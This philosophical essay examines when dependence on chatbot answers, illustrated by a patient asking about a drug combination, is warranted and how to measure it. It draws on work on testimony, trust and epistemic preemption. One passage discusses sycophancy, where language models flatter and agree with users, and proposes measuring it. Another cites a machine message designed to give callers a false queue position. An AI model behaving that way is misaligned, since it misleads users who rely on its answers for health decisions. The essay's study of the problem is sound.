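# Warranted dependence on AI answers and loss of epistemic autonomy: how to tell them apart and measure the difference

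## Testimony, dependence and autonomy: the ideas needed

Epistemic dependence means holding a belief whose support lies partly with someone or something else. Philosophers have studied it mainly between people, such as a patient and a doctor, or two scientists who share an experiment. Much of it is now dependence on AI answers, the statements of fact or advice that a system like OpenAI's ChatGPT gives in reply to a question. Such a system uses a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Some of this dependence is plainly fine, but some looks like a person losing control of their own beliefs, and it is hard to tell which is happening from the questions and replies alone.

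A patient comes home with a new prescription and wants to know whether she can take it with the tablets she already has. She asks a chatbot, reads that the combination is safe, and takes both. A few years ago she would have phoned the pharmacist. She would not have known enough pharmacology to check his answer, and she would not have asked to see the studies. Does relying on the chatbot differ from relying on the pharmacist, and if so, how?

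Many people are in her position. *Nearly half of Americans use AI for health and medication advice* (Sunil, 2026) reports a survey with that result, though it deserves some caution because it came from SingleCare, a prescription-discount company. According to OpenAI's 2026 data, reported in TechTarget's *Which AI chatbots do patients turn to for medical advice?*, nearly a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users, or somewhat under 200 million people, asked a health question at least once a week.

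### How much rests on testimony

In philosophy, testimony covers any telling from which a hearer may form a belief, in or out of court, including a timetable or a stranger's directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that people learn about history, science and politics this way, along with most of what they know about one another. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that philosophers who agree on little else about the subject agree that testimony may be the only way to get anything like the knowledge people think they have. He cites David Hume, who thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony.

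The hearer often seems to have nothing to go on except the speaker's word. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this the Vulnerability problem. It traces to Plato and Locke the view that testimony is an inferior source because the hearer leaves the checking to others, who may be strangers. On that view, the patient was already in a poor position with the pharmacist, and the chatbot only makes that weakness more visible.

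### Hardwig's case for deferring

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that her position was a good one. He begins with things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and much of it takes years of training to read.

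In Hardwig's argument, person A has investigated a claim, p, and has evidence for it. Person B has no evidence for p, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig holds that B's belief in p is then rational. He admits that B's reasons are odd, because they bear on A's competence, and the case for p is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence. A chain in which each person cites the next supports p only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

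Hardwig then considers an extreme case, in which B has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot assess A's evidence, and may not even understand it. His own example is relativity. He failed to master freshman calculus and suspects that he could never possess the evidence for the theory, however hard he worked. Hardwig thinks B's belief is still rational, because the alternative is absurd. People in any complex culture collectively know far more than one person can take in, so if only first-hand evidence counted, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

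Hardwig rejects, as a general policy, the advice that B should read up and stop depending on A, which he connects with Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself. A talented person could stop depending on some experts, perhaps on any given one, but a person who tried this everywhere would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested", and so less rational than the ones they gave up. Checking up on the expert doesn't restore independence either. If the patient asks two doctors whether her pharmacist is any good, she gains better grounds for believing him but lengthens the chain of dependence, so B now has reasons to believe that C has reasons to believe that A has reasons. Hardwig concludes that patients should not make their own diagnosis, even after some reading.

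On this account, laypeople keep the important power to refuse to defer for reasons that concern the expert as a person, such as that he has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among peers, who can test the argument itself. A layperson cannot, so she has little to judge except the source. The same applies to AI answers, because a user who cannot judge the pharmacology can at most judge the system that supplied it.

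Hardwig grants that deference to experts has limits. When experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or admit that she is choosing on some nonrational basis. If she has no way to find out who the experts are, she cannot defer rationally. He also grants that she can have good reasons to believe an expert's claim even if the claim is false, and even if the expert's own reasons are bad. This last point matters for measuring dependence. A patient who got one wrong answer from a good pharmacist did nothing irrational, and one wrong answer from a chatbot does not show unhealthy dependence either.

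The last part of the paper extends the argument from rational belief to knowledge. Hardwig's example is a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data, and five groups then worked through about two and a half million pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors, he says, will not know how a given number in the article was obtained. He leaves the reader to decide whether a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or whether only the community as a whole knows it. On either view, scientists depend on one another, and the same person is often an expert on one part of an article and a layperson on another.

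Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts most of this but disputes one step. He argues that B's good reason to think that A has good reason to believe p is itself evidence for p, so B does not believe p without evidence. Hardwig had anticipated this objection in a footnote, replying that if another expert, C, has evidence against p, A's evidence counts against C's, and B's confidence in A adds nothing. Almassi's use of "evidence" seems closer to ordinary speech, but the difference matters little here because, as Hardwig observes, most of his own conclusions need only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's. That weaker point is also the one that matters for the patient, because if the reply has no sound basis, her good reasons for believing it are misplaced.

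### Trust without much evidence

The 1985 argument assumes that the hearer has good reasons to believe in the speaker's competence. Often the hearer has few. The patient, for example, has probably never looked up her pharmacist's record. Hardwig returned to the problem in a 1991 paper, which Kappel (2014) reconstructs in *Believing on Trust*. He argued that members of a scientific team must trust one another's character as well as one another's skill. He also argued that the speaker must deserve this trust, because otherwise the speaker's word gives the hearer no good reason to believe anything, whatever the hearer thinks of the speaker. Hardwig accepted that such knowledge is partly blind, but Alvin Goldman later replied that a layperson's trust in experts need not be blind.

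Kappel finds a puzzle in the 1991 paper. If A has good reason to believe that B has good reasons, a chain of justified beliefs connects them and trust is unnecessary. He thinks the interesting case is when people lack sufficient evidence that their sources are sound and also lack evidence that the sources are unsound. For that case, he proposes that trust is a disposition to believe what a source transmits without making any inference about the source. Such trust can ground knowledge when it is discriminating and sensitive to defeaters (information that undermines the grounds for a belief). Defining trust as a disposition helps anyone designing a measure, because one can observe whether a person stops believing when something goes wrong, even if she could never state her reasons for having believed.

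Philosophers have long disputed whether a hearer needs positive reasons before she may believe a speaker. Reductionists hold that she does, and Croce (2022), in *On testimonial knowledge and its functions*, specifies that these must include evidence that does not itself come from testimony. The patient might remember that the pharmacist's earlier advice worked out. Anti-reductionists answer that this requirement is too demanding. Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that most people could not find reasons for a thousandth of what others tell them. The best-known modern version of anti-reductionism is Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle of 1993. Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, restates it as the principle that a person is entitled to accept a proposition that someone presents as true and that she finds intelligible, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge bases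 the entitlement on a presumption that an intelligible message comes from a rational source. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) contains the objection that such a default leaves no adequate way to separate a legitimate appeal to authority from a fallacious one. The objection has some force with chatbots, whose replies are intelligible whether or not a reliable process produced them. But the default entitlement ends when there are stronger reasons against believing, so neither view allows the patient to keep believing a source she has found to be unreliable.

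Burge also claimed that beliefs from testimony differ in kind from beliefs that rest on perception. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, test this claim with an example in which Ben learns that it is three o'clock either from Mary or from a clock. In both cases he perceives a conventional representation of the time and forms the belief without conscious inference. Burge had said that the link between words and facts involves a mind. They reply that the link in the other case involves a clock, and that nobody has shown why minds should fall outside the ordinary causal order. If they are right, the patient's belief is not worse than one she got from the pharmacist merely because a machine produced the answer, and any difference between the two must have another source.

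### Reliance, trust and autonomy

One candidate is what the patient can expect of her source beyond accuracy. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), separates trust from mere reliance. To rely on people is to count on their habits, their fears or their interest in profit. To trust them is to depend on their good will towards oneself, and so to accept that they could do harm while expecting that they will not. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never taken on the job of telling them the time. Only people who trust can be betrayed, and they can go on relying on someone after they lose that trust. Shoppers who learn of poisoned food on the shelves may keep using the same shop because they have no other, counting on the new security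 guards to frighten poisoners off.

Baier models trust on entrusting, in which A leaves something she values in B's care and B has some discretion over how to look after it. A patient entrusts part of her health to a pharmacist in this way, and his discretion includes asking what else she takes, or refusing to answer until he has seen her record. A chatbot may ask her the same questions, but it is far less clear that it bears her any good will, so on Baier's account it is safer to say that she relies on it than that she trusts it. She may still trust the company that runs it, much as a customer can count on a shopkeeper's concern for profit and also trust him not to want his customers harmed. An indicator of dependence should therefore not assume that a person who uses a system every day trusts it.

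Epistemic autonomy means governing one's own beliefs. Elizabeth Fricker describes its strictest form, the ideal of a knower who takes no one's word for anything. Hardwig's argument is a good reason not to want that ideal. A weaker sense of autonomy is compatible with his argument, because a person who relies on others can still govern whom she believes, about what, and for how long. Hardwig claims this kind of autonomy for himself: "I can and do choose where to establish my intellectual autonomy."

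Dependence can be autonomous in this sense without being warranted, or the reverse. It is warranted when it has adequate support, whether from the user's reasons, the reliability of the source or the checks around it. The patient might depend on an excellent source purely out of habit, with no idea what would make her stop, and her dependence could be warranted although she has little control over it. Or she might choose her sources with great care and choose badly. A single score for "healthy dependence" would combine these two failures, which need different remedies.

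### Why counting use does not help

Nobody can observe warrant or autonomy directly, so tracking them requires an indicator, which is a repeatable measurement that serves as evidence of something hidden. The most readily available measurement is volume of use. In December 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own count, more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, up from over 900 million in February, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). This figure shows how much is at stake if the dependence is of the wrong kind, but not which kind it is. Volume figures also need care because they can count different things. The Free Press Journal points out in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* that weekly users are a count of people, while OpenAI's comparison with Google reportedly counts every question that triggers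 a web search, so one conversation can be counted several times. Neither count distinguishes a question about a restaurant from a question about a drug interaction.

Acceptance looks more promising, since it records what people do with an answer once they have it. It fails too, for a reason that a little arithmetic makes plain. Let r be the share of a source's answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that a user accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Her overall acceptance rate is then

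r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose that 90 answers in 100 are correct. One user accepts all 90 and rejects the 10 wrong ones. A second accepts nine in ten answers without checking them, and so accepts 81 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. A third has worse luck or worse judgement, and accepts all 10 wrong answers but only 80 of the correct ones. All three have an acceptance rate of exactly 90 per cent. The quality of their dependence lies in a, the share of correct answers they accept, and b, the share of wrong answers they accept, and neither can be calculated from the acceptance rate alone.

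A lower acceptance rate would not be healthier either. Hardwig's layperson is right to accept nearly everything a good expert tells her. If she rejected a tenth of it at random to feel more independent, most of what she rejected would be true.

A different problem with asking users whether the answers helped is that they may be unable to tell. Yam (2026) found in the Pew Research Center report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. They may well be right, but a patient who cannot assess the pharmacology cannot tell a helpful answer from a merely reassuring one, at least until she experiences the consequences.

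The volume of AI use also changes for reasons unrelated to how well people form beliefs. TechTarget describes a survey of 1,250 American adults, run by Pollfish for the website Insuranceopedia, in which a quarter of respondents said they had used AI in place of medical advice when they could not afford to see a doctor. If doctors' fees rose, people would probably use AI more, even if neither the answers nor anyone's judgement of them changed.

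## Deciding what kind of source an AI answer is

Anyone designing an indicator has to decide early what kind of source a chatbot is, because that determines the test of warrant. A measuring instrument needs a low error rate, while a speaker, on many accounts, must also be honest and answer for what they say. Suppose the patient who asked about her tablets doubted a reading from her blood-pressure monitor. She would want to know whether the monitor was accurate, and might compare it with the one at her doctor's surgery. If she doubted the pharmacist, she could also ask whether he earned more from one drug than another, and what he would do if he were wrong. Which of these questions make sense for a chatbot depends on what kind of source it is.

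Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are epistemic agents. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), from Google, treats them as agents that shape what people know, whereas Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that large language models are epistemic agents. The four main positions are that an AI answer is an instrument reading; that it is testimony, or something close to it; that it is the verdict of an artificial epistemic authority, meaning a source so much better placed than the user that she should defer to it; and that it is none of these but can usefully be modelled as testimony. The positions differ mainly on sincerity (whether a system can be honest or dishonest) and accountability (whether anyone answers for what it tells a particular user).

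### An instrument reading

Sanford Goldberg argued in 2013 that a person's reliance on a thermometer is only as good as her own grounds for it, such as the track record she has observed or her reasons for trusting the manufacturer. The thermometer causes her belief but adds no justification. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, illustrate how this differs from testimony. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature and reads 38.2°C, the makers have vouched for the thermometer in general, but nobody has vouched for that reading. When he asks Penny whether the clinic is open, she vouches for her answer. On the instrument view, the chatbot's reply about the tablets is like the thermometer reading in that nobody has vouched for it.

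The way language models produce text gives this view some support. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe it as a random walk. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words), draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The procedure does not distinguish true continuations from false ones. An answer matches the facts when the probabilities happen to match them, or when something outside the model, such as a document search, constrains the answer.

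This is a good reason not to treat fluent wording as evidence that anyone has evaluated the claim, but it doesn't show that the error rate is high. A system can be accurate without understanding, as a clock can keep good time without any concept of time. The same paper's stronger claim, that these models form no beliefs, is also open to dispute. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) presumes that current systems lack mental states but notes that some philosophers disagree.

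The best reply to the instrument view is that a device's reliability depends on people building, maintaining and using it according to norms. Freiman and Miller note that even atomic clocks drift, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures produces standard time from a weighted average of several clocks and recalibrates any that stray too far. Early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but disagreed in a lukewarm bath, and scientists had to work out which to trust. A reliability figure also holds only for the conditions in which someone established it.

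Treating a chatbot as an instrument is difficult because it has no single scale to calibrate. Suppose that 96 in 100 questions about drug combinations concern common pairs, and that the chatbot gets 95 per cent of those right but only 70 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.70, or 94 per cent. A patient with an unusual pair of drugs who relies on that figure will greatly overestimate the chatbot's accuracy on their question. A chatbot can still be treated as an instrument, but it needs a separate error rate for each kind of question, and new ones whenever the developer changes the system.

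### Testimony, or something close to it

A patient may read a pharmacist's text message and a chatbot's reply on the same phone, understand both equally well and believe them equally. Christopher Green argued in 2010 that machine testimony is genuine testimony. He saw no need to put two beliefs in separate categories if they have the same content and epistemic status, come from the same ability in the believer and feel the same to her.

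The traditional obstacle to treating a machine's output as full assertion is sincerity. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine could assert things only in an impoverished sense, because it could not decide to say something it did not believe. If its output did not match its internal state, it had broken down. Philip Nickel replied in 2013 that a machine's speech is insincere if its function is to report the truth and its designer deliberately makes it fall short for some other purpose. As a real example, an engineer told Freiman and Miller that a call centre's automatic message may give callers a false place in the queue because the designers think this will stop them hanging up.

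Freiman and Miller think it is too strict to require that a machine be capable of insincerity. A passenger learns the same thing from an automated gate announcement as from an employee's, even if only the employee could lie. They propose calling such output quasi-testimony. A machine's verbal output is quasi-testimony in a given context if it meets two conditions. Its makers must have designed it to seem enough like testimony to the hearer, and it must conform to an epistemic norm that derives from, or closely resembles, the norm for human testimony in that context. The hearer's attitude is then quasi-trust, which rests on expectations about how the source ought to behave as well as on its past performance.

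A chatbot's reply easily meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second seems to depend on its developer. A company that trains and tests its system for accuracy holds it to something like a pharmacist's norm, while a company that trains it mainly to please users may not. Bell lists sycophancy, language models' tendency to flatter and agree with users, among the features that bear on whether users are justified in relying on them. A tester can measure sycophancy without deciding whether machines can lie. The tester asks the same question about a drug combination as a user who hopes it is safe and as one who hopes it isn't, and counts how often the answer changes.

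The prefix "quasi" marks four differences that Freiman and Miller saw between machines and people in 2020: machines could not be playful, could not leave the context their programmers had prepared, made different kinds of error, and lacked moral worth. Chatbots now joke and change subject easily, so the first two differences have largely disappeared. The different errors remain important. Freiman and Miller mention a driver whose card was charged $81 billion for a tank of petrol, an error no human cashier would make.

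Freiman had already proposed "technology-based belief" as a third category, for beliefs that come from a non-human source but in ordinary language. His *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024) turns to chatbots and identifies three assumptions that exclude machines from testimony: a testifier must intend to testify, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be a possible object of trust. The requirement of intention looks weak even for people, since readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries although she did not write them for the public. Freiman keeps the human concept as it is and adds "AI-testimony" beside it, for statements that an AI generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that the user experiences much as she would a person's. Weng Hong's *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026) accepts AI testimony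 outright and dismisses quasi-testimony as unnecessary.

Bell doubts that new categories help much. He imagines a professor who receives a student's essay on the Soviet collapse, realises that a language model wrote it, and still learns something about Soviet media. This seems to be a clear case of learning from an AI, but it may fall outside Freiman's definition because the student chose that version from several, so a human was arguably involved. Even with a perfect definition, the professor would still need a way to decide when to believe such an essay.

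### Who answers for the answer

A deeper objection to the testimony view is that a speaker who tells someone something takes on a responsibility, and a chatbot cannot. Schlangen (2025) argued in a keynote talk that assertion requires personhood, because anyone who asserts a claim can be challenged to justify it. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma in which either chatbots do not speak or philosophers must broaden the notion of responsibility.

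Freiman responds by looking for responsibility among the people and institutions behind the system. He concedes that this is difficult, because so many of them contribute to an output that it may be unclear who is at fault for an error. Freiman and Miller also deny that human testifiers are always responsible for the content of what they say. In their example, a constable sends a message asking how his wife is, and the reply reaches him through a neighbour, a woman hanging out laundry and a paperboy. If the constable objects that his wife was ill that morning, the paperboy can fairly say that he is only passing on the message. The wife is still responsible for its content, though, and a chatbot's reply may have nobody in that position.

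The requirement of Sparrow et al. seems too strong as a general rule. If a system got 99 in 100 drug questions right but its operator disclaimed responsibility for every answer, a patient who knew its record would surely still have some reason to believe it. Having no one to explain or correct a mistake is a serious problem, but a different one from having no justification. Marsili's *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* suggests why opinions differ so much here. Philosophers hold several conceptions of assertion, and machine utterances satisfy them to different degrees.

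### An artificial authority

The authority view drops the requirement that the source have beliefs. On the conventional definition, an epistemic authority has superior knowledge or ability in some field and so informs people through testimony. Rico Hauswald, whose 2025 argument Bell reconstructs, observes that people also defer to things that lack beliefs or do not testify. He therefore defines an authority, in Bell's paraphrase, as something that supplies indicators of truth strong enough that a person should adopt the attitude they suggest. By this definition, a chatbot could be an authority on drug interactions without believing or meaning anything. A further dispute is whether the user should replace her own reasons with the chatbot's answer or weigh the two together. *Deference to AI* (2025) favours weighing all the evidence.

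Bell objects that the definition is too broad. A tree's rings indicate its age well enough that a person should believe them, so the rings would count as an authority, and authority would amount to mere reliability. Hauswald could accept this result, but the authority view would then be hard to distinguish from the instrument view. The idea of a superior position is still useful for measurement because it is relative to the user. A system that answers 80 per cent of drug questions correctly is far more reliable than most patients but much less reliable than a good pharmacist.

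Other critics require more than performance. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that something nobody can hold accountable cannot be an authority. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise. They grant these systems only a weak authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice about the paper from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions but not a credible ordinary testifier. Experts usually testify, so these claims seem to be in tension, as DuVall acknowledges. The position makes more sense if expertise is mostly a matter of performance while ordinary testimony also requires sincerity.

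### A model of testimony

Bell suggests leaving the concepts unchanged and treating the AI as if it were a human testifier, for a stated purpose. He adapts a theory of analogy from philosopher of science Mary Hesse. An investigator first lists observable features that a human expert shares with the system, such as a track record. She then checks that, in the human case, those features cause or ground the property she cares about, such as deserving deference. Finally, she looks for known differences that would break that link in the system. If she finds none, she can apply the conclusion to the system.

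The analogy often needs repair. Bell takes an example from Amber Ross, who used Hardwig's account of experts to ask when people may defer to an AI whose workings they cannot understand. One of Hardwig's conditions is that the layperson has not done the expert's reasoning herself. Translated literally, the condition would be that no person or transparent system has done the AI's task, but that would permit deference even where anyone could do the task in a minute. Ross's own condition is that nobody has done the task on the same scale. On Bell's account, the investigator goes back to the human case, finds what the translation left out and adds it to the model.

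This method does not require deciding whether the system can be sincere, only whether sincerity matters to the question. Bell thinks it does not matter when a layperson must choose between two AI systems, because the criteria for choosing between human experts (track records, biases, whether other experts agree) also apply to AI systems. The agreement criterion seems to carry over less well than he suggests. Two pharmacists who trained in different places agree for partly separate reasons, but two systems may share a mistake if they learned from much the same text. Bell himself lists training data among the features with no human counterpart, and he concedes that the method is weaker on questions about a system's internal make-up.

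*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) defends the related idea that users engage in a kind of make-believe in which literally meaningless outputs have a fictional meaning and can still provide knowledge. Bell's version is more useful for designing an indicator because it includes a procedure for finding where the pretence fails.

### Trust that stops asking

None of this settles what attitude the patient has towards her chatbot. On Baier's account, it is safer to say that she relies on it than that she trusts it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* cites Karen Jones for the orthodox view that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* adds to the orthodox accounts another form of trust, in which a person relies on something while putting its reliability out of mind.

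Nguyen's simplest example of unquestioning trust is the ground. A person crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but keeps testing it. On a pavement she thinks about other things, and if it collapsed she would feel something closer to betrayal than to disappointment. In Nguyen's account, trusting a thing without question makes it part of one's own agency, so its failure resembles a failure of one's own memory or hands. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) applies the idea to a shopping list that a couple keep in Google Docs. The writer buys what is on it without asking who added each item, and describes such trust as an open pipeline into the mind, both efficient and dangerous.

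Nguyen gives two reasons to doubt that trusting a device is really trusting its makers. First, some technologies, including machine-learning systems, exceed their makers' ability to understand or control them. Second, a climber with a well-used rope needs to know whether that particular rope will still hold, and the manufacturer's good intentions can't establish that. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, agrees that people do trust objects, though, judging by his title, he has reservations about whether they should.

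Nguyen's account is useful for measurement because an observer can look for trust without first classifying the source. Two patients may follow a chatbot's advice equally often, while one still reads the leaflet that comes with a new drug and the other no longer considers that the chatbot could be wrong. Only the second trusts it in Nguyen's sense. Checking the chatbot once would not prove that she lacks this trust, because it is a general disposition and can survive a moment of doubt. She is not necessarily at fault, since Nguyen thinks limited beings must leave many things unquestioned. Whether her trust is warranted depends on the source and the checks around it, and the four positions require different measurements to assess this.

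| Position | What warrants dependence | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument reading | The system is reliable on this kind of question, and the user has grounds for thinking so | Error rates for each kind of question, with a new test after each change to the system; what users know about those rates |
| Testimony or quasi-testimony | The answer meets a norm of honest and competent telling; on stricter versions, someone also answers for it | Accuracy; whether answers change with the user's hopes or the operator's interests; whether anyone accepts responsibility |
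| Artificial authority | The system is much better placed than the user to judge the matter | The system's accuracy compared with the user's own, on the same questions |
| Model of testimony | The features that justify deference to a human expert have counterparts in the system, and no known difference breaks the link | Each counterpart separately, such as track record and bias; differences that could undermine it, such as shared training data |

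Under all four positions, accuracy on each kind of question is worth measuring, provided that the tester scores it against answers the system did not supply. Even those who insist on accountability, and so think accuracy is not enough, have no reason to think it irrelevant. All four positions also allow for measuring how well users' acceptance follows accuracy, using the share of correct answers that users accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. An indicator can start from these two measurements and report sincerity and accountability separately, so that readers who think only reliability matters can ignore those results and others can still see them.

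## Deciding when deference is warranted and when it costs autonomy

The patient reads in the chatbot's answer that her two tablets are safe together, but she half remembers a magazine article that warned against the combination. She could believe the chatbot and ignore the article, weigh one against the other, or wait until the pharmacy opens. Philosophers disagree about which is best, and the answer affects what an indicator should count as a loss. Letting a vague memory compete with a better source is a mistake if only accuracy matters, but she may be wrong to drop the memory too quickly if it also matters that she governs her own beliefs.

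### Deferring to someone better placed

Elizabeth Fricker, writing in 2006, did not think human beings should aspire to take no one's word for anything. Matheson and Lougheed, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on epistemic autonomy, quote her view that a person who did so would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". Like Hardwig, she thought people depend on others for far too much of what they know to live that way. On her standard, a hearer should defer to someone who is better placed to know the matter and whom the hearer knows to be better placed, rather than to whoever speaks.

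The patient falls short of this standard if the chatbot is no better than she is at judging drug interactions, or if it is much better but she has no grounds for thinking so. Thomas Scanlon set a similar condition in 1972. He wrote that an autonomous person may rely on another's judgement but must be ready to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct, and to weigh it against contrary evidence. Many chatbot users could probably give little reason beyond the chatbot having seemed right before.

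Some philosophers would also limit deference by subject. Few people object to taking an archaeologist's word for the age of a pot, but many are uneasy about taking a moral belief on someone's say-so. An indicator should therefore measure deference on factual questions, such as drug doses, separately from deference on moral ones, such as whether to forgive a brother. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, thinks the word "autonomy" is misleading because the virtue it is used for consists of thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say. That seems right about the virtue, but we still need a word for what a person loses when she can no longer decide whom to believe.

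### Replacing one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski asks for much more deference than Fricker. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) restates her preemption thesis, which holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. She models this on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, which roughly holds that an authority is justified if people would act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by working out what to do. Her version for belief requires a person to judge conscientiously that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by trying to work the matter out.

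She does not regard this as giving up autonomy. In her view, a self-governing person who honestly judges that someone else is more reliable should let that person's belief replace her own efforts. According to a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the authority can be an object or a strategy as well as a person, so the thesis could cover a chatbot.

The main support for the thesis is the track-record argument. Suppose the patient faces 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, such as "safe" or "unsafe". On her own she gets 70 per cent right, the chatbot gets 95 per cent right, and their errors are unrelated.

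| | Her own view is right | Her own view is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is right | 665 | 285 | 950 |
| Chatbot is wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

If she always defers, she gets 950 answers right. She disagrees with the chatbot on 320 questions, and it is right on 285 of those. If she overrules it on one in five of the 320, or 64 questions, without being able to tell when it is wrong, she corrects 7 errors and introduces 57, so her total falls to 900.

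A modest ability to spot errors does not rescue her. Let h be the share of the chatbot's 35 correctable errors that she overrules, and f the share of the 285 correct answers she disagrees with that she overrules. Her total is then

950 + 35h − 285f.

She does better than always deferring only if 35h is greater than 285f, which means she must be more than eight times as likely to overrule the chatbot when it is wrong as when it is right. If she overrules half of those errors and a tenth of those correct answers, her total is about 939, which is lower than if she had always deferred.

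Several philosophers accept part of Zagzebski's view and reject her defence of it. Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), agrees that an authority's word replaces other reasons but denies that Raz's argument explains why. Wright, in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016), also holds that the argument does not carry over from politics to belief. I think one relevant difference is that a person either obeys an order or does not, but can hold a belief more or less firmly.

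In the example, when the patient and the chatbot agree, they are right on 665 of 680 questions, so the chance of error is about one in 45. When they disagree, the chatbot is wrong about one time in nine. If she has discarded her own reasons, she has to treat both cases as having a one in 20 chance of error. Christoph Jäger objects in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption gives bad results, especially where the person and the authority already agree, and this is one such result. When the two disagree, the patient does best to side with the chatbot over the magazine article if she must choose now, but the disagreement is a reason to phone the pharmacist. Comparing her opinion with the chatbot's helps only if hers has a separate origin. If a chatbot wrote the magazine article, agreement between the two would be much weaker evidence that they are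 right.

### Four reasons to hold back

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether people should let an AI system's verdict replace their own reasons. He sees the appeal, since some systems outperform experts in narrow fields and do not tire. He also says they work without social or economic pressures, but this is hard to accept for a commercial chatbot whose developer wants users to come back.

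Lange thinks the standard objections to preemption become more serious with AI. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record already takes into account whatever they know, and so set aside a fact it never had. They may find it harder to notice that the system has gone wrong, because its answers show no hesitation or self-doubt. A doctor who drops his own reasoning in favour of an unexplained scan result loses the grounds he had and gains none that he understands.

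He proposes a "total evidence" view, on which the output of a reliable system adds to the user's reasons and does not replace them. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system, as when the patient asks a system tested on adult doses about a newborn.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
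- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a kidney condition she never mentioned.

Whether this answers the track-record argument depends on which condition applies. The argument holds only if the source is 95 per cent reliable on the question at hand, and a system that is outside its field or has a known fault may not be. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions fall outside the chatbot's tested field and it gets only 25 of them right. If the patient uses her own judgement on those 50, she gets 35 right and her total rises from 950 to 960. But if the chatbot would have got 40 of the 50 right, she gets five fewer right by using her own judgement. A warning sign therefore justifies withholding deference only if the source does worse than the alternative in the cases where the sign is present.

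A conflict between authorities is simpler. If two sources are each right 95 per cent of the time on such questions, and their errors are unrelated, they are equally likely to be right when they disagree. Their track records give the patient no reason to prefer either, so she should suspend judgement or find a third source.

A defender of preemption can accept these three conditions without much trouble, because they concern whether the source is an authority on the question. The main dispute is over what role the user's own reasons should play. The patient with a kidney condition knows something relevant, but she can often add it to the question and ask again, which Lange allows. This brings in her evidence without setting her judgement of pharmacology against the chatbot's. But almost anyone who wants to overrule a source can find something it may have overlooked. The track-record argument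 then applies to her too, because she must be right often enough about when an omission matters.

In practice the two sides are closer than their definitions suggest. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a restricted preemption thesis that permits rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases, and Lange's rule also leads to deference when none of his four conditions holds. Lange adds that the user should keep doing enough of her own reasoning to notice when a condition does hold. He admits that few current systems qualify for default deference, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks and a way for users to detect problems. Narrow medical-imaging systems come closest. A general chatbot's scope has no comparably clear boundary, so its users would struggle to apply even the first condition.

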